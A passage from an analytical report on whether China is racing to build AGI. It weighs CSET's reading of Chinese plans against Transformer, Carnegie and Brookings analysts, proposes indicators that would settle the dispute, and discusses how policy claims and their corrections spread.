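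Aschenbrenner predicted that China would join a race but did not report that it had. The Commission, which advises Congress on China, made the programme the first recommendation in its 2024 report. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The recommendation was about what America should do, so repeating it adds no evidence for Helberg's claim about China.

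Wang's message ran as a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* the day after President Trump's inauguration. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and cited it in support of every proposal. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million.

The meaning of "race" changed as well. Some of President Biden's advisers feared that whichever country reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. Under President Trump, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology, and Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". An aide who reads in a 2026 memo that America must win the race should therefore check what the author means by winning.

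Commercial motives don't make the claim false. Some of its supporters have no money at stake, and others may have invested because they believed it. The companies that make the claim don't always get the policies they want. In July 2021 President Biden responded to the argument about Chinese rivals with an order calling for more competition at home.

The critics' evidence also needs checking. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 academic publications and found three main complaints about the narrative: it exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology companies and harms cooperation. Some of the paper's supporting data are old, such as a count of 61 notable American AI models and 15 Chinese ones. That count is weak evidence of the size of the gap, which CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measured in months in 2026. The paper also gives the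 2020 market value of the relevant American companies as $9.8 billion, which must be in trillions, since Apple alone was worth more than $1 trillion that year.

### Which Chinese texts each side relies on

CSET's William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang have made the most detailed case that China is serious about AGI. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) described work at about 30 Chinese organisations and identified three routes to general AI: ordinary machine learning, including large language models; brain-inspired AI, which includes attempts to map and copy the brain's wiring; and connecting human brains to computers.

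They relied on the State Council's 2017 plan, which names all three fields, and on what the organisations wrote about themselves. For example, a national laboratory led by the internet company Baidu announced in 2017 that it would build a research platform for general AI. In 2021 Alibaba's research arm said it wanted its model to become the world's leading one for AGI.

These sources are good evidence of what Chinese researchers want to do, but weaker evidence of what the state will pay for, because institutes and companies everywhere describe their work in terms that attract money. Hannas and colleagues also took the phrase "first-mover advantage" in the 2017 plan to imply an ever-widening lead, because AI might learn to improve itself. They may be right about the technology, but the phrase is common in business and doesn't show that the State Council had self-improving AI in mind.

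However, they rejected the term AGI as ambiguous and too closely tied to human intelligence, preferred "general AI", and called it unproductive to ask who would get to AGI first. By early 2026 CSET was describing their team's work as a warning about China's "aggressive pursuit" of AGI, the term its own analysts had argued against, though its readers would probably not have recognised "general AI". The team has kept adding evidence that China is trying several approaches, including a December 2025 report that CSET lists on "embodied AI", which gives AI a physical body such as a robot.

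Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, Kyle Chan of Brookings and Graham Webster of Stanford see China's priorities differently. Sheehan told Transformer that Party leaders ask what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals in five years' time. He pointed to the 2025 AI Plus policy, which is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Transformer also cites a *People's Daily* article in which the state economic planners compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

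Chan relied more on spending than on texts. He contrasted the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are spending on data centres for AGI with Chinese developers' efforts to improve efficiency, adoption and links to physical machines. Webster, who has edited translations of Chinese policy for years, doesn't see an "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI in most Chinese writing. This is a specialist's judgement that a reader can't check against a single document.

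Their evidence has gaps too. A policy for spreading AI through industry wouldn't be expected to set out a long-term research goal, so the absence of AGI there proves little. Transformer also contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Such figures go out of date quickly. By October 2026, according to some reports in Tony Peng's digest, DeepSeek was raising more than $12 billion.

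Under China's current five-year plan, released in March 2026, the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in Transformer's translation. Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that Beijing hasn't committed to any approach, and "explore" is indeed one of the weaker verbs in official Chinese. But Hannas and Chang could fairly reply that general AI is now in the country's main planning document, and that exploring several paths is what they have been describing since 2022. Chinese nouns have no plural form, so the plural in "paths" is partly the translator's choice.

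### What would settle the dispute

Though their conclusions differ, CSET and Transformer both report that Chinese scientists hold varied views about how to reach AGI. Transformer cites two who argue that true AGI needs a body: Zhu Songchun, who leads an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's top prize. CSET treats this variety as an extra threat, since one of the other routes might work, while Transformer sees it as a sign that China isn't in the race Washington imagines.

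The phrase "racing to AGI" combines three claims. There is strong evidence that some Chinese companies and institutes are trying to build AGI, little evidence that the state has made it a top priority, and even less that Beijing expects the first country to build it to win a decisive advantage. A Manhattan Project makes most sense if all three claims are true, though someone might support one for reasons unrelated to China.

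| Evidence to look for | Points to a state race | Points to practical use first |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Beijing gathers them for one or two laboratories | They stay spread among companies and provinces |
| Follow-up to the five-year plan | A deadline, budget and lead agency for general AI | More adoption targets, like those in AI Plus |
| Research budgets | Fast growth at the institutes Hannas and Chang list | Most new money goes to factories and hospitals |
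| Leaders' speeches to officials | Being first will be decisive | AI will help with growth and an ageing population |

Transformer found no concerted move by the government to centralise computing power. A secret programme might leave few documents, but the chips, electricity and researchers it needed would be harder to hide. Until signs of these appear, an official can safely write that leading Chinese organisations want to build AGI, and that there is little public evidence that the state is racing to build it first.

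### Why some conclusions spread further

Timing helped CSET's study attract attention. Defense One opened its story with the parade, which gave readers a reason to care about procurement that week. If the study had come out in mid-August, it might have interested only specialists.

A single large number helps too. "Nearly 3,000 contracts" is easy to repeat and sounds alarming. Defense One didn't give the contracts' known value of $535.5 million, which is just as easy to repeat but makes the subject seem smaller.

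Busy people can rely on a well-known name instead of judging a source themselves. Chin introduced the data as the work of Georgetown researchers, and few readers would have asked how many people had checked the language models' sorting. The name "Manhattan Project" similarly brings to mind a secret, urgent and successful programme before anyone has explained what the new one would do.

Whether a conclusion reaches policy may depend most on whether it fits a pending decision. The three letters about chip exports all needed evidence that Nvidia's products could help the PLA. A story about DeepSeek provided that evidence, while CSET's list of 338 suppliers addressed a broader question. Simple rankings are also in demand, and an analyst who names a leading country is easy to quote. Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar wrote that "who is winning" is one of the questions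 officials ask them most often.

These explanations come from a few cases that people noticed because the claims spread. To test the explanations properly, a researcher would have to compare widely quoted reports with similar ones that nobody quoted.

### Do corrections spread as far?

Nobody seems to have measured whether corrections to work on Chinese AI reach the people who read the original claims, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. Corrections rarely get publicity or official hearings, and nobody has a list of the original readers. Those who liked the claim have little reason to pass the correction on. It may also arrive after the policy decision has been made. He and Heeks quote a reminder that American officials in the Cold War made policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, both of which proved fictional.

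Small errors can last because nobody has a reason to look for them. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They called this a 16% rise, but it is 20%. The mistake understates their finding, and anyone could have found it with a calculator.

Authors can help corrections reach readers by keeping the list from step 3 of the method and writing to everyone on it when something changes. They should also put the correction, with its date, at the top of the report's web page, because few people open a separate notice.

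An even easier step is to write the short version of a finding before someone else does, with the main caveat in the same sentence as the number, so that a journalist would have to remove the caveat deliberately. CSET could have written, "Among 338 organisations that won at least two public contracts, which may not be typical, companies with no declared state owner won the most contracts, but state-owned ones won most of the known money."
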